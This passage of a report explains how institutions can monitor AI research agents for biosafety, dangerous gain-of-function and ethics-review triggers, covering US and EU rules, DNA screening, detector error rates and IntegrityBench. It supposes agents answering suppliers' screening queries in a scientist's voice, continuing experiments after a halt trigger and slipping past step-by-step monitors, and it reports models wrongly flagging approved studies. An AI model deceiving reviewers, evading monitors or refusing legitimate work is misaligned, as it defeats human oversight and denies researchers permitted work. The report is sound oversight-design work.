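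All 36,000 experiments could therefore have gone ahead without triggering any IBC requirement. The number of experiments and the model's degree of independence don't reliably indicate whether the Guidelines require review. If GPT-5 had next proposed testing its best DNA design in living bacteria, a natural step for a biologist, that one protocol could have needed registration or approval, even though it would have passed through the same software and perhaps used the same gene.

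### Orders, protocols, hosts and volumes

Biosafety triggers should be easier for a monitor to recognise than triggers for research on people, because an experiment's class depends less on its purpose than on material facts, such as which organism receives which DNA and in what volume. An automated laboratory needs most of these facts before it can run the experiment.

When an agent orders synthetic DNA, the monitor can get the sequence, supplier and delivery address from the order. The DNA is exempt as long as it stays outside cells and nobody has packaged it to enter them, so the IBC doesn't need to review every order before it goes out. But ordering is a good time to ask which host the laboratory will use, because the IBC may need the delivery time for its review. Some suppliers also sell genes already inside living bacteria. The exemption does not cover those products, so the monitor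 has to check the product type as well as the sequence.

Submitting a protocol to a cloud laboratory is often the agent's last reversible step. Initiation happens later, when a robot mixes the DNA with cells under conditions that let the DNA enter them, but the agent may have nothing further to do before then. The monitor should hold the submission if the protocol combines DNA with living cells and no matching record exists. An instruction such as "add tube 14 to plate B" identifies neither the gene nor the organism, so the monitor may have to check the laboratory's inventory, which should list both.

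Remote work can also make it unclear whose committee is responsible. The Guidelines cover research that a supported institution conducts or sponsors. A university that pays a commercial cloud laboratory to run its agent's protocol is probably the sponsor, and would then have to ensure compliance even if the laboratory receives no NIH support. The two organisations should agree in advance which IBC will review the work, since otherwise each may assume that the other's committee has reviewed it.

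Changing the host or vector can move an experiment into another class. For example, an agent trying to increase protein yield might test the same gene in five bacterial species. The first four are harmless, and the laboratory has registered them under III-E. The fifth belongs to Risk Group 2, whose members cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, so that experiment needs IBC approval before it starts. The agent treats all five species alike, as values in a list. A monitor can catch the change by comparing the host and vector in each protocol with those on the registration, and holding any protocol whose host or vector isn't listed.

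An agent may also select a cheaper laboratory with weaker containment. Biosafety levels run from 1, the least strict, to 4, and the Guidelines specify a level for many kinds of experiment. Currently, NIH must generally approve any departure from that level, although an IBC can allow weaker containment for some experiments. The draft policy would let the IBC decide for Risk Group 2 biological agents. This is one of the simpler checks because the booking request normally shows the level.

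A monitor can detect scaling up from the culture volume in the protocol. It can pause work on any culture above 10 litres and look up why the work was previously exempt. Twelve one-litre flasks are harder to judge, because the phrase "more than 10 liters of culture" in the provision does not specify whether the limit applies to each vessel or to the whole experiment. The monitor should add up the volumes and let the biosafety office decide.

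Some work cannot proceed even with local approval. NIH has paused all research it identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function work, and an institutional biosafety committee cannot lift that pause.

### DNA-order screening

Many DNA suppliers already use software to screen the kinds of orders that agents would place. The software compares the requested sequence, and usually the protein it would encode, with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and returns the closest matches. A specialist at the supplier then decides whether a match is a cause for concern, since dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. If the match is concerning, the supplier asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and may refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

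Suppliers seldom publish their screening error rates, but *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) reports an open test. After developers updated their screening tools, the tools flagged on average about 97 per cent of the computer-designed test sequences that were most likely to keep a harmful function. The researchers chose those sequences to be difficult, so the remaining 3 per cent is not the miss rate for ordinary orders. The result also does not show how often the tools stop harmless orders, which matters to a laboratory whose agent places hundreds of them.

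Rules on screening synthetic DNA orders have been changing. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but a May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced. The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance recommends good practice for suppliers and customers but is not legally binding. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. An institution can avoid much of this uncertainty by restricting its agents' purchasing tool to suppliers that screen every order, wherever the laboratory is.

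Screening would still be a poor substitute for a biosafety check, because it looks for hazardous sequences, while a committee's duties also depend on the host, the containment and the institution's funding. The order for green fluorescent protein should produce no match in any of the six experiments above, yet two of them need IBC approval before they start. Screening can also flag exempt work. If a diagnostics laboratory orders a short piece of a pathogen's gene as a reference sample and never puts it into a cell, the supplier may well flag the order. That use would be exempt from the NIH Guidelines, although other laws on dangerous agents could apply.

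Under NIH's draft, investigators and the IBC would assess an organism built from several sources by considering the risk group of each source, the function of each sequence, and the chance that the sequences together do something that none does alone. They would start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host. A supplier sees one order at a time and usually doesn't know what the customer will combine it with. An agent's plan may contain the full list of parts, so the institution's monitor has a better chance of detecting a worrying combination.

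An agent could also weaken the human part of screening by answering a supplier's question about what a sequence is for. If the question goes to an inbox the agent reads, the agent could send a fluent reply that the supplier would reasonably take as a scientist's statement about her own work. The purchasing tool should send such questions to the person responsible for the run, copy the biosafety office, and block the agent from answering.

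## Research that could be misused or could make a pathogen more dangerous

Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results someone could also use to cause harm. In biology, the main fear is that someone could use them to make a weapon. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news report reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, explains the term this way. Gain-of-function research changes an infectious agent or toxin so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

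A biosafety committee mainly asks whether a laboratory can contain its work. Dual-use reviewers also ask what the finished organism, or the knowledge of how to make it, could do outside the laboratory. They often have to predict this because the organism doesn't exist yet.

US policy now depends heavily on such predictions. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research. It also requires a federal review before the government funds research that might become DGOF.

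### From listed agents to judged risk

Earlier US policies started from lists. The 2012 policy on dual-use research named 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, and covered a project only if it involved at least one of each. The May 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pathogens that could cause a pandemic once enhanced. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that it replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories into which more of them might fall. The move away from lists therefore began before 2026, but an investigator still had to ask first whether her biological agent belonged to a covered group.

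The 2024 policy barely operated. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5 an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it, and two days later NIH rescinded the notice explaining how researchers should comply.

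The 2026 policy drops the list of agents and keeps a list of outcomes. Research with a biological agent can be DGOF if it leads to at least one of these:

- the agent becomes more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules);
- immunity or a vaccine works less well against it;
- it resists useful drugs or other countermeasures, or becomes harder to detect;
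- it becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- it can infect different hosts or tissues;
- people, animals or plants become more susceptible to it;
- an eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of these categories to the Fink Report, a 2004 study of how people might misuse biotechnology. Anyone who turns the list into software should work from the policy's own text, because summaries differ from it. For example, the policy's sixth outcome includes animals and plants as well as human hosts, but Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, mentions only human hosts.

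An outcome alone doesn't make a project DGOF. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as a substantially negative effect on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. It gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. Put together, the definition is

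Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is research that involves a biological agent, that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and that could have significant negative societal consequences.

The first element excludes very little. A biological agent is any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living organism, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources, and natural or synthetic components count too. Many ordinary laboratory projects therefore involve a biological agent, and some will also involve a listed outcome in a trivial way. Most exclusions must therefore come from the condition about consequences. That condition is also the hardest for software to assess, because it depends on what would happen in hospitals, farms and markets after an accident or a theft.

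### Prohibited and reviewable work

Potential DGOF has the same definition, except that the middle element requires only that the research "could potentially result in" a listed outcome. The government cannot fund DGOF, but it can fund potential DGOF after a federal review has concluded that the research isn't DGOF.

The boundary between the two depends on likelihood, and the policy gives no percentages. It says that research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Strictly, that explanation belongs to the phrase "has the potential" and not to "could potentially result in", but it is hard to see what else the second phrase could mean. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". If the research could have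 serious enough consequences, the categories seem to work like this:

| Experts' view of a listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Available as usual |
| A non-trivial likelihood | Potential DGOF | Only after federal review |
| A substantial risk, or the project aims at it or has already achieved it | DGOF | None |

"Prohibited" here means that no federal money may support the work. According to the policy, stopping all American DGOF research would take new legislation. A university that receives federal life-sciences funding must still look for privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF on its premises and report it once a year. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures, though not doing so may hurt their chances of federal funding later.

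### From attestation to the 24-hour notice

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to that decision in writing, even when the answer is no. The federal review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year. An agent can prepare the analysis, but the investigator must attest to it herself. She would be unwise to sign without reading the agent's planning notes, because an auditor could find a prediction there that contradicts her attestation.

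If the project may meet a definition, the researcher must write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with her institution's review entity before she submits the proposal. The review entity is a committee of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee must add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, and include safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. The institution's designated DGOF contact certifies that every federal application is accurate and truthful.

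The agency then sends the material to an independent review body that serves the whole federal government. Its members are to include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if an emergency or national security justifies it. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

The duties continue after the money arrives. The review entity checks the mitigation plan at least once a year, and the investigator must evaluate her research continuously. What she has to do about a new risk depends on what she learns:

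| What the investigator learns | What she must do |
|---|---|
| A project without federal review may be potential DGOF | Halt, analyse the risks with the review entity and inform the funder |
| The risk in a reviewed project has increased | Halt and notify the review entity, the institutional contact and the funder, who decide whether to change the plan or review it again |
| Any project may be DGOF | Halt immediately and notify the same three within 24 hours |

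An investigator who fails to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF may lose her current funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Her institution faces the same penalties.

### Guidance that has not appeared

The funding agencies had 120 days from July 20, until November 17, 2026, to tell institutions how to apply these requirements. NIH, the largest funder of this work, doesn't appear to have published its guidance by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, includes NIH notices as late as November 16 but none on DGOF since July, and advises institutions to keep watching for guidance. There is also no public sign of the federal review body, which the agencies should have set up by October 18.

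The policy gives conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue guidance. Its implementation section allows 120 days, but its introduction allows 180, until January 16, 2027. An agency could therefore claim that it still has time. That claim would be awkward for NIH, because its notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day period. That period ended on November 25, even if it is counted from the public release on July 28.

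Two other deadlines definitely fall on January 16. By then, every institution with federal life-sciences funding must have its review entity and institutional contact, and agencies should have written the new conditions into their grants and contracts. These conditions make compliance with the policy relevant to whether the government pays.

The 2025 suspension of federally funded potential DGOF research continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. Potential DGOF research is reviewable in principle, but nobody seems able to complete a review at the moment. If an agent's federally funded plan appears to fall into this category, the monitor should stop the work and tell the investigator, because an action queued for approval could wait for months. This instruction, and any test that scores agents against it, will need to change when the review body opens.

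### Forecasting an outcome

If a rule names 15 biological agents, monitoring software can check a research agent's plan for those names and their synonyms and identify nearly all of them correctly. Software can't match "non-trivial likelihood" to anything in the plan, because somebody has to forecast what the experiment will do. The policy's standard for that forecast is what people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect.

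A monitor's estimate of 3 per cent, even if it is a good one, therefore doesn't settle the matter, because experts might regard 3 per cent as trivial for one outcome and alarming for another. At most, the monitor has predicted how a group of experts would judge the plan. That prediction is still useful for picking out the few plans that the review entity should read, provided nobody treats a low number as clearance.

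Agents add a difficulty that the policy doesn't address. It applies the definitions to "research" without specifying whether that means one experiment or a whole project. Suppose an agent tests 100 variants, and experts would put the chance of a listed outcome at half a per cent for each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one variant has the outcome is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent.

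Each experiment might qualify as "highly unlikely" even though the series as a whole clearly has a non-trivial likelihood. A person who ran four such experiments a year could reasonably consider them one at a time, but an agent that runs 100 in a week should not. A monitor that scored each request separately would clear all 100. The safer reading is that the investigator must judge the whole series, including any variants the agent is allowed to add later.

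Lists remain useful for some checks. The new policy leaves in force the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain biological agents and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The policy also bars federal funding for life-sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States, and requires the government to publish a list of them. Once that list exists, a monitor can check a foreign contract laboratory against it before a research agent books the laboratory. A match on any of these lists is a good reason to stop, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the work is not DGOF, because an unlisted biological agent can still meet the definition.

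RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper, recommends that federal agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined, objective criteria for DGOF, which could support reviews by experts and AI. This would greatly help a monitor, which could then apply the same criteria as the committee. Forecasting would still be necessary, but the criteria would make it possible to see why two forecasts differ.

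If a monitor's alert explains in detail why a plan might produce a dangerous biological agent, a malicious reader could use that explanation. The policy mentions such information hazards in its definition of serious consequences, and directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises the security of research. The full explanation should therefore go only to the investigator, the review entity and the institutional contact. The research agent and any shared channel should receive only a notice that the work has stopped.

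### Results that trigger a halt

The triggers for research on people and animals mostly concern something the agent is about to do. The DGOF trigger can also depend on what the agent finds, because the definition covers research that "achieves" a listed outcome as well as research that seeks one. A project that looked harmless can therefore meet the definition when its results come back. By then the last reversible step has passed, so the monitor has no tool call left to block.

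Suppose an agent is running a federally funded project that nobody expected to be dangerous. At 11 pm on Friday, the laboratory returns a measurement suggesting that one variant may meet the definition of DGOF. The agent orders a repeat, as a careful scientist normally would after a surprising measurement, and the repeat starts at midnight. The investigator opens the log at 9 am on Monday, 58 hours after the first measurement arrived.

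It isn't clear whether she has already missed the deadline. The policy requires notice within 24 hours if the research "may meet" the definition, but it doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start when the data arrive or when somebody understands them. She could argue for the second reading, but it would be a weak defence because the policy penalises a failure to recognise unanticipated DGOF, and she had left the results to a program that couldn't recognise it. The repeat is a more serious problem because the duty is to halt immediately, and repeating the experiment continues the research, even if the only purpose is to rule out a measurement error.

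A monitor for this kind of work has to check results before the agent acts on them. The investigator and the review entity could agree in advance which measurements are relevant to the seven outcomes and which values should stop the project. When a result matches one of those values, the monitor would block new experiments, including repeats, and call a person. In May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, NIH told researchers to identify "safe actions to halt" suspect work. In an automated laboratory, that means keeping containment and cold storage running rather than simply cutting the power.

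Some of these halts will be false alarms caused by noisy data. Losing a few days seems acceptable, given that "may meet" is a low threshold. A missed trigger is more worrying. If nobody measures a variant's dangerous property, the research has achieved the outcome but no result shows it, so reading results can't replace the forecast made at the start.

### Designs that stay on the computer

The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research. A federally funded team may build models and software, and may use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology rather than restrict it. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow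 developments.

The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent designed this way, if the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF. A research agent can cross that line by adding one sentence to its plan. For example, if it ranks designs on a computer and then writes that a contract laboratory should make the best three, the investigator has to evaluate the project, even though nobody has ordered DNA or started laboratory work.

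This is a good place for a monitor to pause the work, because the change is visible in the plan and easy to undo. If the monitor waits until the order is placed, only the supplier's screening is left to catch a problem.

A federally funded institution must still assess computational projects that the policy doesn't prohibit, even if it almost always finds that they may go ahead. It must evaluate all of its life-sciences research against the definitions of DGOF, and the policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics.

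There is a reasonable case for this lighter treatment, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a ban would block much useful modelling, including vaccine design. But copying a design file is far easier than stealing an organism, and no one can recall the file once it is published. Norman and Bailey argue in *Nature*, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories*, that dual-use policies should reflect the risks that AI creates while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses. An institution could let agents design freely but hold any attempt to publish or send out the designs until a person has read them, without waiting for the government to act.

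### Complaints about breadth

Many scientists object that the policy could cover too much research. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy broadly defines several categories of research, and that shutting down this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning work that helps detect and treat disease.

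Others support tighter control but worry about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter rules, said that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a *Science* report quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts were already calling the executive order vague and overly broad.

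Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked what specific gap a new review committee would fill. The Congressional Research Service had described one a year earlier: no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, and the Select Agent Program is only a partial exception. The new policy partly fills that gap because institutions can now lose their funding. It does much less about private laboratories, which the Service also identified as largely outside federal oversight.

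The government's main answer is that some research is too dangerous to do at all. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, made this argument for the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*, adding that the whole research enterprise must assess its risks and that researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for doing so. The policy also states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh such benefits against the possible harm.

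A laboratory cannot tell from this whether its own project is covered. The policy leaves that to the guidance, which is supposed to set review standards. Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the policy, offers a better defence of the open wording, arguing that no number of lists can cover everything the life sciences will produce, so people still have to think and discuss.

He is right about lists, but a policy can rely on judgement and still explain its terms. The agencies could publish worked examples of "substantial risk" without naming any pathogens. The policy itself lets potential DGOF proceed after review, so the microbiologists' fear of a shutdown also looks overstated. Their fear is more accurate for this autumn, while the suspension continues and there is no sign of anyone to carry out the review.

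### German committees and European export licences

Germany relies more on researchers to govern themselves. In 2014 its main public research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, recommended that institutions set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. These committees advise scientists in any discipline whose work carries a serious risk of misuse, so they can consider a purely computational design on the same terms as a laboratory experiment. Their advice is generally not binding. This approach makes escalation easier for a monitor, since there is someone to ask about almost any worrying plan, but it provides fewer firm conditions to check.

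By contrast, the European Union's export rules, Regulation 2021/821, rely on a detailed list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including certain pathogens, toxins and genetic material. Sending a listed item outside the EU requires a licence regardless of who funds the research, and sending technical information electronically counts as an export. The controls on technology don't cover basic scientific research or information already in the public domain.

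In 2012, the Dutch government applied such rules to a manuscript, requiring a group of virologists to obtain an export licence before they sent it to a journal in the United States. It then granted the licence. A research agent could do the equivalent by emailing a protocol abroad or uploading it to a cloud laboratory in another country. The monitor has access to the file and usually its destination, and can compare the file's contents with the list. It is harder to tell from a file whether the work counts as basic research, so that question should go to the institution's export-control office before the agent sends anything.

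## Recognising triggers automatically

A monitor can look for approval triggers with fixed rules applied to tool calls, with classifiers run on plans and protocols, or with a language model that applies the text of a rule to an agent's whole record. Each method suits different elements of a trigger and produces different errors.

Suppose a university library asks its agent to get more students to return books on time. Over a week, the agent exports the records of 400 students with overdue loans, writes a friendly reminder and a stern one, sends each student one of them at random, and compares how many books each group returns. It notes in its plan that the results might make a conference paper. The university requires review of all research on people, whoever pays for it.

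| Detector | Input | Possible output for the library project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The name and parameters of one tool call | "Hold: email to more than 100 people, no approval number" |
| Classifier | The text of the plan or protocol | "Research with human participants: 0.71" |
| Language model with the rule's text | The rule, the plan, messages, tool calls and results | "Research purpose: probably met (plan, line 14). Intervention: met (random assignment, line 212). Approval: unknown." |

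### Fixed rules

With fixed rules, a person writes the conditions in advance, and the software checks each call's parameters against them to allow, hold or block the call. The same call always gets the same result, the check happens before the call goes out, and anyone can read the rule to see why the call was stopped. Fixed rules work well for plain facts, such as the species on an order or a culture volume above 10 litres. DNA suppliers' screening software makes a similar comparison.

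False alarms usually come from missing context. The rule in the table would stop the library's newsletter as well as its experiment, because the call doesn't include the purpose. A rule usually misses an action because its author didn't foresee the case, such as an order for "40 mice" typed into a free-text box, or a new mailing tool that nobody has added to the list.

A simpler option is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. Fuchs and colleagues tried this with their data-analysis agent at European XFEL. In 13 one-hour sessions with staff, they found that the agent's behaviour varied with the underlying model, its reasoning setting and the exact wording of the instructions. They recommend hooks, pieces of code that run automatically whenever the agent reaches a certain kind of action. Their software didn't support hooks at the time, so they based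 this recommendation on the failure of written instructions, not on a trial of hooks. It is still convincing, because a hook runs regardless of what the model generates.

The same sessions helped show which actions a rule should hold for approval. At first the agent sent a stream of approval requests, including some to read harmless files. The researchers concluded that it should request approval for editing and executing code, but not for reading, so that people can focus on the decisions that matter.

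Letting agents read files without approval is a good default for most of their work, but opening a folder of patient files for research can itself require approval. An institution could mark its private sources and pause an agent before it first reads from one, while letting it read everything else freely.

### Classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. For approval triggers, the examples could be old plans and protocols, labelled with the committee's decisions about them. The classifier outputs a score for each trigger, usually between 0 and 1.

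Classifiers handle varied wording better than fixed rules do. A classifier can learn that "volunteers", "respondents" and "raters" often mean people in a study, without anyone listing every synonym. It also uses little enough computing power to run on every draft of every plan, and the institution can adjust its threshold to balance missed triggers against false alarms.

Many errors in automatic recognition come from words whose meaning depends on context. "Mouse", "culture" and "subject" all have meanings unrelated to ethics review, and "no human participants" shares most of its words with its opposite. Classifiers also do badly on work unlike their training examples. This is a particular concern here because a committee's files contain only submitted projects. A project that should have been submitted but wasn't will be missing from those files, and someone assembling the training data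 might even include it as an example of work that needed no review.

*Chat-IRB?* proposes a more ambitious version, in which language models fine-tuned on IRB literature and an institution's own data would screen submissions before review, check decisions for consistency and support the board's deliberations. Drawing on experience of running an Austrian research ethics committee, Grohmann (2025) warns in *EthicAlly* that a system trained on one committee's decisions may reproduce that committee's bias, for example against interview-based research.

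The objection is strongest when software is used to judge whether a study is acceptable. A trigger detector only flags studies for somebody to look at, so a committee's dislike of interviews would do less damage. But if the committee routinely let one kind of study through without a determination, the classifier would learn not to flag it. None of the studies discussed below tests a classifier trained to find approval triggers, so they give no error rates for one.

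### Language models that read the rule

Here the institution gives a general-purpose language model the text of the rule and the agent's record. For each element of the rule in turn, the model must answer "met", "not met" or "unknown", and quote the passage of the rule and the line of the record that support its answer. The model needs the "unknown" option because facts such as the funder are often missing from the record, and it would have to guess if it could only answer yes or no.

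A language model can connect a sentence in a research plan with a tool call made days later. When a rule changes, as NIH's biosafety rules soon may, the institution can replace the rule's text instead of collecting new training examples. The quotations also save time, because a reviewer can check a quoted line in seconds, while a score such as 0.71 gives her no evidence to check.

The model may invent a quotation, but ordinary software can catch that by searching the log for the exact words. A real quotation that the model has misread is harder to catch, and a person will usually have to check for it.

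Answers can also change from one run to the next. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, measured this with Japanese-language clinical research documents. Over ten trials with an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o listed between three and eight benefits to participants, averaging 5.3. When they specified which parts of the document to use, what to extract and how to lay it out, the model listed exactly two every time. A monitor should therefore get more consistent results by asking about one named element than by asking whether a plan raises any ethical issues, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

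In the same study, the models sometimes shortened the drug name "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", dropping the letters that mark a biosimilar (a near-copy of the original drug). Similar omissions could change a legal answer. For example, a monitor that shortened "deer mice" to "mice" might classify the work as outside the US Animal Welfare Act regulations.

Any detector that reads everything also raises a confidentiality problem. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, point out that IRB applications can contain details, such as the name of a tribal community, that researchers leave out of the published paper to protect participants. Sending those details to an outside company's model could breach the researchers' duty to the participants. Running the model on the institution's own computers gives more control, but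 Hosseini and colleagues warn that the staff and equipment required could cancel out the savings.

### Judging the project as a whole

Nothing the library's agent does in a given day looks much like research on people:

| Day | What the agent does | An ordinary explanation | Element it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Notes in its plan that the results could make a conference paper | Publicity for the library | Research purpose |
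| Tuesday | Exports the records of 400 students | Routine administration | Information about living people |
| Wednesday | Assigns each student one of two reminders at random | Testing a template | Manipulation of what people see |
| Thursday | Sends the reminders | Overdue notices | Communication with them |
| Friday | Compares how many books came back | A performance report | Analysis of the information |

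Together, the five steps describe an experiment on 400 students. The difference between checking steps and checking the project is easy to write down. Let Eᵢ(s) mean that step s provides evidence of element i, and let ∃s mean "there is a step s such that". A monitor that checks each step separately raises an alarm only if

∃s [E₁(s) and E₂(s) and … and Eₙ(s)],

so one step has to provide evidence of every element. A monitor that judges the project raises an alarm if

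[∃s E₁(s)] and [∃s E₂(s)] and … and [∃s Eₙ(s)],

so the evidence can come from different days. Every project that sets off the step-by-step check also sets off the project check, but the library's experiment sets off only the project check.

The monitor would keep a list of each rule's elements, with the evidence found so far, and update it after every action. It has to raise any alarm before Thursday's mailing, because nobody can recall the emails afterwards. If the monitor first detected the research purpose in a draft paper the following week, the students would already have received their reminders.

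Suppose the library project is split between two agents, one that plans it and one that sends the emails. The sentence about a conference paper appears only in the planner's log, so a monitor attached only to the mailing agent would miss the purpose. An institution can fix this by labelling every run with its project number and letting the monitor read all the logs that share that number.

Project-level checks also raise false alarms, because they can combine facts from unrelated activities. If the same agent sends the library's newsletter and analyses old circulation figures for a historian, the record contains both contact with people and a research purpose, but neither job is research on the newsletter's readers. The monitor must therefore determine whether the elements concern the same activity, which requires a language model or a person rather than a simple checklist.

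When the problem is a quantity that builds up, as with the caged mouse's water or the long series of low-risk pathogen experiments, the monitor needs only a running total with a fixed limit, not a language model, provided someone has decided what to count.

### Forty triggers in 10,000 actions

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose an institution's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 40 of them need approval. The detector flags 95 per cent of the actions that need approval (its sensitivity) and 2 per cent of those that don't (its false-positive rate).

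It will catch 38 of the 40 triggers and miss two. Of the 9,960 harmless actions, it will flag about 199. The institution therefore gets about 237 alarms, of which only 38, or 16 per cent, are right. In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and a share p of actions that are true triggers,

share of alarms that are right = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)].

The formula shows which improvements would help:

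| Change to the detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 199 | 16% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 38 | 100 | 28% |
| Fixed rules first clear 9,000 harmless actions | 38 | 19 | 66% |
| The same, but the detector flags 10% of the harmless actions that remain | 38 | 96 | 28% |

Catching every trigger would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. Using fixed rules to clear obviously harmless work first, such as editing code or reading public papers, looks far more effective, as long as the rules never clear a true trigger by mistake.

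However, the last row is probably closer to what would happen. The 960 harmless actions left after the easy ones are removed resemble triggers, such as the newsletter, the customer survey and the study that already has approval. A detector is likely to misclassify a larger share of these than of the full 10,000.

If a second detector checked every alarm, and it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 36 correct alarms and four false ones would remain, so 90 per cent would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because the evidence suggests that two language models tend to mistake the same look-alikes for triggers.

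### Benchmarks of research integrity

In *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, IntegrityBench, around such look-alikes. They asked 47 researchers what violations they had observed, and drew 18 kinds of misconduct from the answers. Most are forms of scientific dishonesty, such as fabricating data or exaggerating a result. Four are close to approval triggers, including starting a human study without ethics clearance.

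Each misconduct task is paired with a legitimate version that differs in one decisive respect. In one pair, a colleague asks the model to delete three samples as contaminated, which would turn a non-significant result into a significant one. In the misconduct version, the laboratory notebook contains no sign of contamination. In the legitimate version, somebody recorded the contamination at the time, and the registered analysis plan allows the exclusion. In the human-study pair, the legitimate version has an approved protocol. A model that refuses everything therefore does well only on the misconduct tasks.

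The researchers tested 18 model variants from five families, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each variant answered ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 36 tasks, and did so five times with different amounts of pressure from colleagues or the institution. The average scores out of 100 for the four relevant pairs were:

| Subject of the task | Violation | Legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|
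| Duties to human participants, including ethics review | 76 | 42 |
| Regulatory clearance | 87 | 72 |
| Permission to use data | 83 | 67 |
| Dual-use risks | 76 | 70 |

The approved human study had the second-lowest average score of the 18 legitimate twins, and the best variant scored only 51 on it. The models therefore tended to fail on the same case, which makes it less likely that one model will correct another's false alarms. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the pattern to surface cues that help a model notice misconduct but also appear in legitimate work.

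The score of 42 averages several kinds of question, so it doesn't mean that the models raised a false alarm 58 per cent of the time. When models had to name the violation, or answer that there was none, they were right in 72 per cent of the misconduct tasks but only 42 per cent of the legitimate ones. When they had to choose what to do with a data file, they were right in 89 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

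Part of that last gap probably comes from the test itself, since naming the violation meant picking from 19 options and choosing an action meant picking from four. The gap between 72 and 42 per cent is more informative, because the options were the same. It suggests that a monitor should start by asking a model which elements the record supports and whether an approval is on file, rather than whether the plan violates the rules. Those questions direct the model to the facts that separate the twins.

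The models scored worse under pressure, and the effect depended on the kind of pressure. Without it, they averaged about 75 on both halves of the benchmark, misconduct and legitimate tasks. Anonymous alerts about deadlines and performance barely changed the misconduct score (74) but cut the legitimate-task score to 61. Direct appeals from named senior colleagues lowered the misconduct score to 69 and the legitimate-task score to 65.

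This matters for a monitor because it needs the team's messages to find out what the work is for, and those messages are full of deadlines and requests from senior people. One solution is to extract the relevant facts from the messages in a first pass, then apply the rule to those facts in a second pass, without the surrounding conversation.

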